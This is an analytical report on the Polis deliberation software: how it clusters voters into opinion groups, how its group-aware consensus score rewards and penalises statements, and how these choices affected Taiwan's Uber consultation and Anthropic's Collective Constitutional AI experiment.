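1. Dogs are more loyal than cats.
2. Dogs are better company than cats.
3. Trains should allow pets.
4. Owners should take a sick pet to a vet.

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| B | | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| C | +1 | | | +1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
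| E | | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| F | −1 | | | +1 | 2 |

The example does not apply the seven-vote minimum. Each of the first three statements has two agree votes and two disagree votes, so the average is 0 and the missing votes in those columns become 0. The fourth statement has an average of +1. Polis subtracts this average, which makes the whole column 0, so the one statement everybody supports does not affect the groups.

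The answers to statements 1 and 2 are correlated, since A agrees with both and D disagrees with both. The first axis therefore combines them equally. A participant's position on it is the sum of their two values divided by √2, which keeps the scale the same. Statement 3 is uncorrelated with the other two and becomes the second axis. The first axis accounts for 50% of the variation and the second for 33%. The remaining 17% does not appear on the map.

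| Participant | Position before correction | Correction | Position after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.41, 1.00) | 1.00 | (1.41, 1.00) |
| B | (0.71, −1.00) | 1.15 | (0.82, −1.15) |
| C | (0.71, 0.00) | 1.41 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| D | (−1.41, 1.00) | 1.00 | (−1.41, 1.00) |
| E | (−0.71, −1.00) | 1.15 | (−0.82, −1.15) |
| F | (−0.71, 0.00) | 1.41 | (−1.00, 0.00) |

A and C agree on every statement they both voted on. C starts half as far along the first axis as A because C did not vote on statement 2. The correction removes part of this difference.

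With six points, only k = 2 is possible. Suppose the two centres start at A and D. B and C are closer to A, while E and F are closer to D. The centres then move to the averages of these groups, (1.08, −0.05) and (−1.08, −0.05). Nobody changes groups, so the calculation stops. A, B and C are the dog people, and D, E and F are the cat people. The squared distances add up to 5.0, and the average silhouette coefficient is 0.39, which indicates moderate separation.

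The result no longer shows the dispute over trains. A and D take one side and B and E the other, but each of the two groups includes people from both sides.

### Why nobody can rebuild the reported groups

If the centres start at A and B instead, the same six participants end up in different groups. C and D are now closer to A, while E and F are closer to B. The centres move to the averages of these groups, no participant changes group, and the calculation stops with A, C and D in one group and B, E and F in the other. This grouping is worse, with squared distances that add up to 8.2 instead of 5.0 and an average silhouette coefficient of only 0.12. But k-means cannot reach the better grouping from here, because every point is already in the group with the nearest centre.

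The usual remedy, according to EPFL, is to run k-means several times from different starting points and keep the best result. Polis instead starts each calculation where the last one ended. It carries over the axes of the map, the centres of the small clusters and of the opinion groups, and the count of how often a new number of groups (k) has scored best. This saves computing time and presumably keeps the map from shifting abruptly while people are watching it.

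The reported groups therefore depend on the order of events as well as on the final votes. Two conversations that end with identical vote tables can still have different groups if the votes arrived in a different order or a moderator rejected a statement earlier in one than in the other. The exported data contain each participant's final group and the time of every vote, but not the intermediate results or the times of the calculations and the moderator's decisions, so outsiders cannot check the reported groups. Gelauff tried to recover the groups from the exports but could not do so in any meaningful way.

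To see how much the history might matter, Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, keeping Polis's other rules. His result matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. The history may not explain all 42 mismatches, because he also found several bugs in the code, and his reconstruction could have caused some of the differences. He does not claim that his numbers are better, but a reasonable analysis of the same votes gave a different number of groups in more than a third of the conversations.

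The first calculation in a conversation needs a random starting direction for PCA, but this choice rarely changed the results in Gelauff's test. Gelauff tried six random starts in each of 180 conversations, and the results were identical in 97.8% of cases. This is expected because Polis's PCA method repeatedly turns the starting direction towards the line of greatest spread and reaches it from almost any start. K-means can get stuck, as the pet example shows, so the inherited centres are more likely to cause trouble than the inherited axes.

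An organiser can avoid the problem by running a new analysis after voting closes, as Gelauff recommends. Huang and colleagues say they used Polis's standard method for the American experiment, but they published their data and calculations, so other researchers can at least rerun the grouping and compare the results.

### What the Uber map leaves out

In the Uber conversation, the first axis of the map accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes and the second for 6.2%. If the 98 statements had varied equally and been uncorrelated, each axis would have accounted for about 1%. The division was therefore much stronger than expected by chance, and two groups were a reasonable summary of it.

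The map leaves out the other 72% of the variation, which is spread over dozens of further dimensions, none accounting for more than 6.2%. Some of it is presumably noise, such as careless votes, and some is opinion on single issues that had little to do with whether people liked Uber. Two participants could therefore be close together on the map and still disagree on many statements. Filling in missing votes with averages probably exaggerates how much the map leaves out, though. Answers to two statements can only correlate among people who voted on both, so missing votes make the statements look less related than they are. With complete votes, the first axis would probably have accounted for more than 22%.

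Small and colleagues interpret the first axis as support for or opposition to Uber and the second as attitudes to regulation, which were largely independent of views on Uber. The second axis accounted for less of the variation in votes, partly because most people supported regulation and so voted similarly on it. They also judge from the map that the people most opposed to regulation tended to have strong views on Uber, either for or against it.

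Dividing the map into two groups removed most of the information that the second axis had preserved. The border separated supporters of Uber from opponents, so supporters who wanted strict rules were in the same group as supporters who wanted none. Enthusiasts at the edge of the map were also in the same group as people just on the pro-Uber side of the border. Moats and Tseng found that the statements contained more varied positions than two camps, which is consistent with this. The table of votes still contains those positions, but a score based only on the two groups cannot distinguish between them.

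## The consensus score and what it rewards

Once the software has sorted participants into opinion groups, it gives every statement a group-aware consensus (GAC) score. The score estimates the chance that, if one member were drawn at random from each group, all of them would agree with the statement.

### The formula

For each group, the software first estimates the chance that a member agrees:

P = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

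Both counts cover only the votes that members of that group cast on that statement. The software then multiplies the estimates for all k groups:

GAC = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Without the added 1 and 2, P would be the share of the group's voters who agreed. The additions work like two imaginary votes in every group, one of them an agree vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the additions set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, avoid a division by zero, and smooth estimates based on few votes. If all of a group's voters agree, P is 4/5, or 0.80, with three voters and 0.997 with 300.

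"All votes" includes passes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* defines it as the number of people in the group who vote at all on the statement, and lists pass as a vote alongside agree and disagree.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, checked the formula against Polis's own output. Using the exported votes and Polis's groups, they recalculated the scores for a conversation with 371 statements. Every result was within one ten-billionth of the score Polis had exported, so the software ran the formula as published, at least in that conversation. The check matters because a bug disabled the published routing formula for more than a year.

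### A worked example

In an invented conversation, the software finds a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 (P = 77/82 = 0.94) | 6 (P = 7/22 = 0.32) | 82% | 0.30 |
| Y | 60 (P = 61/82 = 0.74) | 15 (P = 16/22 = 0.73) | 75% | 0.54 |
| Z | 40 (P = 41/82 = 0.50) | 20 (P = 21/22 = 0.95) | 60% | 0.48 |

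Fewer people support Y than X, but Y scores higher because three quarters of each group agree with it, while most of the small group rejects X. The developers designed the score to work this way.

Z also beats X by a wide margin, which is harder to defend because only half of the large group and 60% of all participants support Z. Z beats X because, apart from the small effect of the imaginary votes, the score is the share of pairs, each made up of one person from each group, in which both people agree with the statement. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. Both people agree with Y in 900 of them, with Z in 800 and with X in 456.

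Blair and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of supporters, this product is highest when each group contributes the same number of supporters, or as close to it as group sizes allow. Most people would probably expect equal percentages. In their example, the groups have 70 and 30 members, and 60 people in total support a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, the product is 0.36. If 30 people from each group agree, which is 43% of the large group and all of the small one, the product is 0.43. The score can therefore rank a statement that most of the large group does not support above one that has a majority in both groups.

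This can happen only at low or middling scores. No P can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the lowest P. A score of 0.54 means that estimated agreement is at least 54% in every group, and the cut-off of 0.723 in the American experiment guaranteed at least 72% in each. An organiser who reads only the top of the list is therefore fairly unlikely to meet cases like Z, which are more likely further down.

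### What else follows from multiplying

The formula does not include the number of people in a group, so each member of a small group has more influence. One more person agreeing with Y would raise Y's score by 0.034 in the group of 20, but by only 0.009 in the group of 80.

A small group can also block a statement. If all 20 of its members disagreed, its P would be 1/22, or about 0.045, and the score could not exceed that even if the other 80 people all agreed. The Computational Democracy Project describes this as intended. The imaginary votes weaken this veto for tiny groups, so a group of three who all disagree still has a P of 0.20.

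Short of a veto, strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in another. Estimates of 0.90 and 0.60 give the same score, 0.54, as estimates of about 0.735 in both groups. A simpler rule, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks statements by the agreement rate in the least favourable group, so strong support elsewhere cannot compensate.

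Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable, because each additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1. If 75% of every group agrees, the score is about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. A statement with no votes scores 0.25 with two groups and 0.03 with five.

Because of the default of one half, a statement can score well before one of the groups has voted on it. Suppose 40 members of one of two groups have all agreed with a statement and nobody in the other group has seen it. It scores 0.49, slightly more than Z, although there is no evidence of agreement between the groups. The score doesn't show how many votes were cast, so an organiser has to check the counts for each group.

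### Passes and shared disagreement

Only agree votes raise P, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagree vote. Suppose there are two large groups. If 60% of each group agrees with a statement and the other 40% passes, the score is about 0.36. If 75% of each group agrees with another statement and 25% disagrees, the score is about 0.56. The second statement ranks higher even though it is the only one that anyone disagreed with.

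This is a slightly odd fit for vTaiwan. The organisers were looking for rough consensus, which depends on whether people who withhold agreement object or merely have no view. The stricter treatment is still defensible, because people pass when they are confused, indifferent or poorly informed, and counting their passes as consent could let obscure statements through. It probably lowers the scores of technical statements most, such as those about insurance law, because many participants don't know enough to answer them.

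The score also identifies only shared agreement. If everyone in both groups rejects a statement, its score is close to zero, lower than if the statement had split the groups. Participants united against something can show it through the score only if somebody writes the opposite statement and the moderator accepts it.

### The statements that typify a group

Polis has a separate measure, called representativeness, for finding the statements that distinguish one group from everyone else. It uses the same estimates but divides them:

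R = P in the group / P among all other participants

For statement X in the example, R for the large group is 0.94/0.32, or about 3. Members of that group are about three times as likely as other people to agree with X, so X would help describe the group. For Y, R is 1.02, so knowing that someone agrees with Y barely helps predict which group they belong to, and Y would be a candidate for common ground.

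A high ratio can arise by chance when few people have voted, so according to Small and colleagues, the software multiplies R by a statistic that grows with the confidence that the groups really differ. It does this for both agree and disagree votes, but describes a group by a statement the group disagrees with only if it finds no suitable statement the group agrees with. The software ranked the statements most typical of the pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups this way.

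*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a critique of Polis by a linguistic anthropologist, describes the consensus statements as those with the most agree votes in each group. That measure is easy to confuse with the group-aware score, which would be low for a statement that had the most agree votes in one group but was widely rejected by the other.

### The case for the score

The developers mainly argue that the score protects minorities. If organisers ranked statements by overall agreement, a group with 80% of the participants could fill the top of the list with its own demands. The Computational Democracy Project calls this the "tyranny of the majority" and says the score is more likely to select an option that 70–80% of every group favours than one that a couple of large groups push through. Small and colleagues add that the score respects minority dissent.

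Another argument for not weighting groups by size is that participants in an open consultation are volunteers, so a group's size partly reflects which side recruited harder. If the large group in the example doubled to 160 people who voted in the same proportions, overall agreement with X would rise from 82% to 88%, but X's score would stay at 0.30. This suits the Uber consultation, which was not meant to count participants. The argument is less persuasive for the American experiment, where the researchers had recruited a sample to match the adult population on several characteristics, so a group's size gave some indication of how common its views were.

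Either way, the score protects only dissenters whom the software has put in a group of their own. Suppose 80 people out of 100 agree with a statement and 20 disagree. If the software puts the 20 in one group and the 80 in another, the score is 0.045. If it instead splits the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with ten dissenters in each, the score is 0.62. In the Uber conversation, supporters of Uber who wanted strict rules had no group of their own and therefore no veto.

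Conversely, the score can rank a statement with broad support low because of how voters happen to be divided into groups. Blair and colleagues applied the score to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47%, and his supporters disagreed a good deal about the other candidates, as one would hope for a candidate who bridges divisions. The score ranked him 11th out of 12, presumably because one of the groups had almost entirely rejected him. Blair and colleagues attribute the result to the score's reliance on a single division into groups, and the Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

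### Does it favour vague or obvious statements?

The Uber results lend some support to the common suspicion that statements win support across groups by being so broad that each side can read them in its own way. Small and colleagues observe that several topics drew majority support in one wording and divided people in another. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi service could improve. The two groups also disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated and whether its drivers drove more safely, but both wanted fair regulation and put safety first. In each case, the groups shared an aim but disagreed about the facts or the people involved.

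Small and colleagues think a fixed questionnaire would have missed these subtleties. They have a point, since a government can act on the knowledge that taxi drivers accept the need for better service. The two sides also agreed on a specific requirement, that drivers should have to carry liability insurance.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit or prohibit in particular cases. For the Uber data, they had one language model invent 60 cases and another play 30 people with different interests, who judged how each statement applied to the cases. They did the same for three Polis conversations from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy. They then compared each statement's ambiguity with the agreement rate in the group that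 agreed with it less, which they report closely tracks Polis's consensus score. They found no significant association in any of the four conversations.

This evidence is useful but fairly weak. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the simulated judgements and those of real people on 20 university speech policies, but they did not make this comparison for any Polis conversation. They also did not adjust for statement length or translation errors. They could have missed a real tendency to favour vague statements, although a very strong one would probably have shown up.

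A statement can also be clear but useless. In the earlier example with six participants, everybody agreed that owners should take a sick pet to a vet. With the dog people and the cat people as groups, that statement scores 0.64, the highest possible score in that conversation. The proposal to allow pets on trains, which people disagreed about, scores 0.25. A hard-won compromise can get the same score as a statement nobody ever disputed, because the votes look the same. An organiser has to read the statements to tell them apart.

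### What an agree vote leaves out

An agree vote doesn't show how much a person cares. A passenger who mildly prefers cheaper rides and a taxi driver who fears for his income each have one vote per statement. Small and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 and planned to let participants mark statements as important to them. Grouping partly makes up for the problem, since people with a lot at stake may vote alike on many statements and so form a group with a veto. But this works only if their shared interest is one of the main divisions on the map.

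Dong and colleagues analysed another experiment that suggests why strength of feeling matters. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, wrote statements meant to express the common ground of small groups in the United Kingdom, and the members rated them on a seven-point scale. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or only slightly in favour, but the amount of disagreement barely changed. Polis records slight and strong agreement as the same vote, so a shift from strong to slight agreement would not lower a statement's score.

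Agreeing with a statement doesn't always mean wanting someone to act on it. Blair and colleagues calculated scores for a Polis conversation in Seattle about raising the minimum wage to $15. The top statement was a prediction that customers would have to pay more and a worry that they might then spend less. Supporters and opponents of the increase could both accept this, but it isn't a recommendation on whether to raise the wage. The Uber instructions asked participants to begin their statements with "I feel", which invited opinions as much as proposals, and the statements with broad support included remarks on the value of flexible work and the uneven quality of taxis. In the American experiment, agreement was closer to an endorsement, because participants knew the statements would become rules for a chatbot.

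### Is it a consensus?

Connor objects to the word "consensus" itself, arguing that the developers have turned it from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. Part of her criticism concerns later experiments in which a language model writes the statements, and she does not test the score. But she also quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His association tried Polis once and gave it up. He saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had labelled as consensus, and he thinks people can reach consensus only by talking in person.

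Simple arithmetic supports part of his complaint. Polis scores each statement separately, so it doesn't check whether the same people support the whole list. Suppose 75% of each group agrees with each of four statements. Every participant could reject exactly one of them, in which case nobody would accept all four. A list of popular statements can also contain two that conflict, or leave out what one side would demand in return for accepting the other's favourite. People who negotiate a compromise have to deal with these problems.

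The developers are aware of the danger. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that it is fair to ask whether Polis is meant to measure opinion or to build agreement, and the Project's methods guide discusses the risk of engineering a false consensus. Small and colleagues describe the output as a map to inform later stages of a decision. If the score is taken only as a way to list promising points for people to discuss, most of the objections become much weaker. They remain strong when people use the list without discussing it first, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

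### Did the Uber consultation use the score?

It is unclear whether the score played any part in the 2015 Uber consultation. Small and colleagues published the formula in 2021 without saying when the software began calculating the score. They present the common ground in the Uber conversation as the statements with "the most agreement, across the conversation", which suggests a ranking by overall agreement. They explain that Polis's detailed report lets organisers sort statements by the group-aware score, but Polis also shows participants a plain list of majority opinions. The 95% support for better taxis that Miller reports is also a simple percentage.

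The choice of measure would have made little difference for the most popular statements. Suppose that 95% of voters agreed with a statement and that the smaller group cast 30% of the votes. Even if every voter who did not agree belonged to the smaller group, 83% of that group would have agreed, and the group-aware score would be about 0.83. At 80% overall agreement, the two measures can differ much more, because agreement in the smaller group could be as low as 33%. The group-aware score might therefore have changed the lower part of the Taiwanese list, but probably not the statements that made the consultation famous.

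## What changes when the number of groups changes

The group-aware score has one factor for each opinion group, so the number of groups, k, affects the score of every statement. The software chooses k based on how well separated the groups are on the map, regardless of how k affects the scores.

### What a score of 0.723 requires

If a statement has the same level of support in every group, its score is that level raised to the power of the number of groups, apart from the small effect of the imaginary votes. The table shows the support such a statement needs to reach 0.723, the cut-off in the American experiment, and what it scores if 90% of every group agrees.

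| Number of groups | Support needed in every group to reach 0.723 | Score if 90% of every group agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.59 |

The first row shows a single group only for comparison, since Polis always looks for at least two. With one group, the score would be the overall agreement. A statement with 90% support in every group passes the cut-off with two or three groups but fails with four or five, even though the votes are the same.

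An organiser could remove this effect by taking the k-th root of each score, which gives an average (the geometric mean) of the groups' agreement rates. The statement with 90% support would then score 0.90 whatever the number of groups. Scores from different conversations would be easier to compare, but the order of the statements within a conversation would not change.

In small conversations, the imaginary votes make the effect larger. vTaiwan's conversation on AI regulation had five groups. If seven people in each group saw a statement and all agreed, each factor would be 8/9 and the score only 0.55. The same 35 agree votes, divided between two groups, would give 0.90.

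### How the order changes

Lower scores don't matter much if the organiser takes the top statements, but changing k can also reorder the list. In an invented conversation, group A has 60 people and group B has 40, and everyone votes on statements X and Y. The software then splits B into two groups of 20.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Score with two groups | Agree in each half of B | Score with three groups |
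|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 57 | 32 | 0.74 | 20 and 12 | 0.53 |
| Y | 51 | 34 | 0.70 | 17 and 17 | 0.56 |

X leads with two groups, but Y leads with three, mainly because B now supplies two of the three factors instead of one of two, so its preference for Y counts for more. Even if X's supporters in B were evenly divided between the halves, Y would still lead narrowly, by 0.561 to 0.559.

The gap is wider because X's opponents in B are all in the same half. If support is p + d in one half and p − d in the other, their product is p² − d², so the score falls as the difference between the halves grows.

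The result also depends on which group splits. If A divided into halves of 30 and B stayed whole, X would score about 0.67 and Y about 0.57, so X's lead would grow. A bloc whose members all vote alike contributes one factor to the score, but may contribute two at the same size if its members' opinions differ in two distinct ways. In principle, a well-organised campaign could exploit this by having its supporters vote in two different patterns on side issues, though they would have to do so on enough statements to affect the map.

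### Which minorities get a veto

When there are more groups, a dissenting minority is more likely to have its own group and so be able to veto a statement. Suppose there are two groups of 50, and everyone agrees with a statement except ten people in the second group. The statement scores 0.77 and passes the cut-off used in Collective Constitutional AI. If the software puts those ten people in a third group, the score falls to 0.08.

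The developers' argument that the score protects minorities is therefore stronger when k is high. But a high k is not simply fairer, because each additional group is another possible veto. In this example, ten people block something that the other 90 want. The top-ranked statements would tend to be ones nobody minds, which may be less useful to a government than a proposal that most people want and a few oppose.

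### How many groups Polis reports

Polis usually reports two groups. The table compares the number of groups Polis reported with the number Gelauff recalculated from the final votes. The recalculation gave a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one.

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
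| Fresh calculation (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

The share with four or five groups rose from 8% to 24%. Neither set of group counts is known to be better. Gelauff did not recalculate the scores, so it is unknown how often the different counts would have changed the top-ranked statements.

The minimum is two groups because the silhouette coefficient can only be calculated for two or more. Dividing people who broadly agree may do little harm to the ranking. If both groups support each statement at about the same rate, every score is roughly the square of overall agreement, and squaring doesn't change the order. The harm is greater when the groups differ on a few statements, because those statements then drop down the list.

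Three conversations had five groups, the maximum, in the reported results, and 12 did in Gelauff's fresh calculation. Some of them might have had six or more if the software had tried higher numbers, so the maximum may also constrain the result, although Gelauff writes that only the minimum does.

### How four Uber groups became two

The Uber conversation began with four groups and ended with two. Audrey Tang describes the first four as Uber drivers, taxi drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers, all with strong views. Tang says participants saw that they had friends in every camp, proposed more nuanced statements, moved towards the middle and merged into shared groups. In another talk, Tang says that the groups merged after "a week or so" and that a majority consensus took another week to form.

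In the daily data that Moats and Tseng used, the number of groups fell faster, from four on July 15, the first day of official voting, to three on July 16 and two on July 17. A Polis data scientist recalculated these groups for them afterwards, so participants may have seen different groups. The live software might have kept four groups for longer if it already waited for a new number of groups to score best several times in a row before switching.

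In either case, the number of groups could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, because the software redraws the map as people and statements arrive. The first day had only 22 statements, and six of them were facts about the participant, such as being a taxi driver or having used Uber. Moats and Tseng presume that the organisers meant these identities to become the starting groups. As participants added more opinions on Uber, these would have outweighed the facts. Polis now lets organisers mark such facts as "meta-statements", which, according to Gelauff, the software ignores when it forms groups. It is unclear whether it did so in 2015.

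Tang's names for the four groups are also doubtful. "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver" were among the least popular statements on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with two sizeable groups of drivers. Moats and Tseng could not tell what characterised the four groups.

### Did the groups become more moderate?

*à le gouvernement* (Tang, 2015), a set of slides for a talk in Paris, gives more specific evidence of a change of opinion. At first, 45% of participants were in the anti-Uber group and 54% in the pro-Uber group. The anti-Uber group's leading statement was that Taipei should cancel Uber's company registration, and the pro-Uber group's was that they preferred Uber to a taxi when not in a hurry.

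On the next slide, the groups have 43% and 56% of participants, and each has a new leading statement. The anti-Uber group's statement is that the transport ministry is responsible for acting against unlicensed vehicles. The pro-Uber group's statement praises UberX for breaking an unwritten rule that taxi drivers had to join a fleet to survive. Tang calls the ministry statement more moderate and says that the UberX statement persuaded 2% of the participants, including some taxi drivers who had just read it.

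In *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Nishio quotes a machine translation of a 2016 blog post by Tang that also gives the percentages of support. The first pair of statements had 75% and 77% support, and the second pair had 87% and 93%. Tang explains that Polis displayed the most popular statements first, which led participants to write statements that would appeal to more people.

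Moats and Tseng's list of statements does not fit this explanation well. The statement about the ministry's responsibility appears to be one the moderator entered on June 30, about two weeks before official voting began. The demand to cancel Uber's registration dates from July 16, so the milder statement came first. The statement about taxi fleets appears to be the one the moderator wrote to replace a participant's remark about occupational associations. These matches come from comparing different English translations, but if they are right, neither statement was a participant's attempt to win over the other side. At most, participants came to favour milder statements the moderator had supplied.

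The change in the size of the groups is also weak evidence of persuasion. Two per cent of the 1,238 participants in the final groups would be about 25 people. Newcomers or a small shift in the border between the groups could account for that. Moats and Tseng had daily data that could have shown whether individual participants switched groups. They considered charting each participant's group by day but decided against it, because that would have meant accepting Polis's groups instead of questioning them.

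Tang also says that people agreed on the main points of consensus "regardless of the 4 or 2 groups", and a calculation supports this for the most popular statements. If 95% of participants agree with a statement, it scores about 0.90 with two equal groups and between 0.80 and 0.81 with four, however the dissenters are distributed. The statement about raising the quality of taxis would therefore probably have stayed near the top. A statement with 80% overall support could score anywhere from 0.20 to 0.41 with four equal groups, so the middle of the list could have looked quite different.

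### A different picture of the same votes

Moats and Tseng wanted to find out whether two groups were a fair description of the participants. For several days of the conversation, they drew a network with a circle for every participant and statement, and a line for every agree vote. A layout program pulled connected circles together, so participants ended up near the statements they supported. They then coloured the participants by their Polis group and compared the colours with the positions. When something stood out, they checked the votes and read the statements.

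In the final network, the border between the colours was blurred. Many participants in the anti-Uber group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and some might have accepted giving the company a chance to adapt to Taiwanese law. Moats and Tseng think it would be more accurate to say that this group opposed legalising Uber in its present form. Many participants in the pro-Uber group wanted Uber to carry insurance and follow local regulations, as taxi companies did.

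Moats and Tseng also cite statements that did not fit neatly into either camp as evidence of more than two positions. Some participants suggested using Uber for carpooling, and others were more concerned with the taxi industry's old-fashioned management or the government's failure to enforce its own rules.

The network probably exaggerates how much the camps overlapped. It leaves out disagree votes, as Moats and Tseng acknowledge, so someone who rejected a statement looks the same as someone who never saw it. A statement that nearly everyone supports also pulls all participants together in the network but has almost no effect on Polis's map.

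Moats and Tseng's reading of the statements does not have these problems, but it does not establish that there was a third camp. Two camps can share many opinions, and the group-aware score is designed to find the ones they share. A third camp would show up as a set of people who voted alike on many statements and differently from both other camps. They did not test for this.

They also point out that Polis's own map of the Uber participants looks more like one large spectrum with two poles than two clusters. This may be the better argument against relying on two groups. A spectrum has no natural border, so dividing it into supporters, opponents and a middle group could be as reasonable as cutting it in half. The score would then have included a separate factor for the middle group.

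Moats and Tseng suggest that Polis could always look for at least three groups. This might have given a more varied picture of the Uber participants, but not necessarily more nuanced results. Small and colleagues found that some participants were strongly against regulation. If they had become the third group, they might have vetoed the calls for compulsory insurance and fair regulation that the two large groups agreed on.

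Showing participants two distinct groups may also have hardened the division. Moats and Tseng see a paradox, because Polis needs distinct groups to identify consensus, but displaying them might increase polarisation. Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had examined how the map affects what participants do.

### Are the groups meant to be real?

Polis's developers can reply that an opinion group is only a summary of the votes, not a claim about real factions. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* defines the term as any set of participants with similar opinions on some or all of the topics. An organiser could also define the groups by participants' answers to a few chosen statements instead of using an algorithm. In the Uber conversation, for example, one group could have been self-declared taxi drivers. Small and colleagues add that every measurement reduces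 a complex reality to a few observations. They compare political parties to a clustering of opinions that often forces voters to give up positions they care about.

This is a good defence of the map, which helps people see the main division even if it hides smaller ones. It works less well for the score, because every group in the formula has a potential veto. If two groups and three groups summarise the same votes equally well, it is hard to justify selecting a statement under one and rejecting it under the other. An organiser who accepts the defence should at least calculate the scores for several values of k and check which statements score well every time.

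Gelauff observes that facilitators' reports, the press and academic papers often lead with the number of groups, as if it were a finding about the public rather than part of a summary.

### The two American groups

The American participants formed two groups both before and after Huang and colleagues removed invalid participants and statements. The division was at least partly about individual freedom and the common good. In a post on Anthropic's website, Huang and colleagues give two examples of conflicting statements that failed because the groups did not agree on them. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. They do not say in the post which group favoured which statement, or how much of the division this disagreement explains.

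The paper's main text does not give the group sizes, but anyone can count the members from the published data. The sizes would show whether half the sample or only a small minority blocked a failed statement.

Huang and colleagues measured how divided the participants were overall, from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (agree and disagree votes are equal). The median statement scored 0.25, which would mean a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passed.

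Huang and colleagues selected statements by rank until they had a fixed number of ideas, so having more groups would have lowered the scores without making the constitution much shorter. The number of statements might have changed slightly, since some contain several ideas, but the more important change would have been in which statements entered the constitution.

Statements near the cut-off were the most vulnerable to a change in the number of groups. Suppose one fifth of one of the two groups had formed a third group. The highest-scoring statement, at 0.96, had about 98% support in each original group, assuming support was equal between them. Its new score would have been between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on which groups the few dissenters ended up in, so it would almost certainly have stayed in the constitution. A statement exactly at the cut-off, with about 85% support in each original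 group, could have scored anywhere from 0.21 to 0.69, so it could have stayed where it was on the list or dropped far down.

Many statements scored close to the cut-off. The median was 0.70, only 0.023 below it. If about 113 of the 275 statements contributed to the constitution, roughly 25 scored between the median and the cut-off. With three groups, some of these might have replaced statements that Anthropic used to train the model.

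Huang and colleagues leave sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a rerun with another number of groups. Because the votes and calculations are public, a researcher could easily set k to three, four and five, recalculate the scores and compare the rankings. Producing a full alternative constitution would take more judgement, since two people divided the statements into ideas by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion.

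## Where the cut-off was set and what it excluded

The score ranks statements, but organisers still have to decide how far down the list to go. vTaiwan's organisers set a level of agreement and took statements that reached it, while Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the number of ideas they wanted and accepted whatever level of agreement that produced.

### The 80% rule in Taiwan

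Accounts of the Uber consultation often mention a threshold of 80%. The best evidence for it is an exchange on a Taiwanese government forum. In *Questions about Uber*, Rashbrooke asked Audrey Tang whether the agenda of the public meeting contained only recommendations with at least 80% agreement "from everyone in the Pol.is discussion". Tang said yes and explained that when there were two groups, the threshold was all of the majority group plus half of the minority group. The page has no date, but Rashbrooke also asked how Tang had become digital minister, so the answer probably came a year or more after the meeting.

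The 80% therefore refers to the participants as a whole, not to each group. If the larger group makes up a share m of the participants, Tang's formula gives a threshold of

m + (1 − m)/2

This equals 80% when the groups make up 60% and 40% of the total. Tang reported 56% and 43% for the Uber groups, which gives about 78%, so 80% looks like a rounded figure.

The rule roughly ensures that both sides support a statement. With the Uber group sizes, a statement could reach 80% overall only if at least 54% of the smaller group and 65% of the larger one agreed, assuming both groups voted on it at the same rate. Each minimum is for the case where everyone in the other group agreed.

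Tang's answer suggests that the organisers used a simple percentage, not the group-aware score. Again assuming equal turnout, a statement with exactly 80% agreement would have had a group-aware score between 0.54 and 0.65, so it would have fallen below the American cut-off of 0.723.

There is no sign that the organisers announced the threshold beforehand. The instructions to participants, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, mention a list of shared opinions but no level of agreement. The organisers could have announced the formula but not the resulting percentage, which depended on the final size of the groups. The formula doesn't cover the four groups the conversation began with. Tang does not say when the organisers adopted the formula. If they did so after seeing the votes, they could have set the threshold to include or exclude particular statements, though nothing suggests that they did.

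### Which Uber statements reached the agenda

Two weeks after the meeting, Tang showed the shared statements on slides, without percentages. Uber published percentages for some of them in its own analysis of the votes, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告* (roughly, "Analysis report on the UberX consultation"). Uber had an interest in which statements it quoted, but it worked from data vTaiwan had released, and its 95% figure for the statement on taxi quality matches Miller's. The table compares Uber's figures with Tang's slides.

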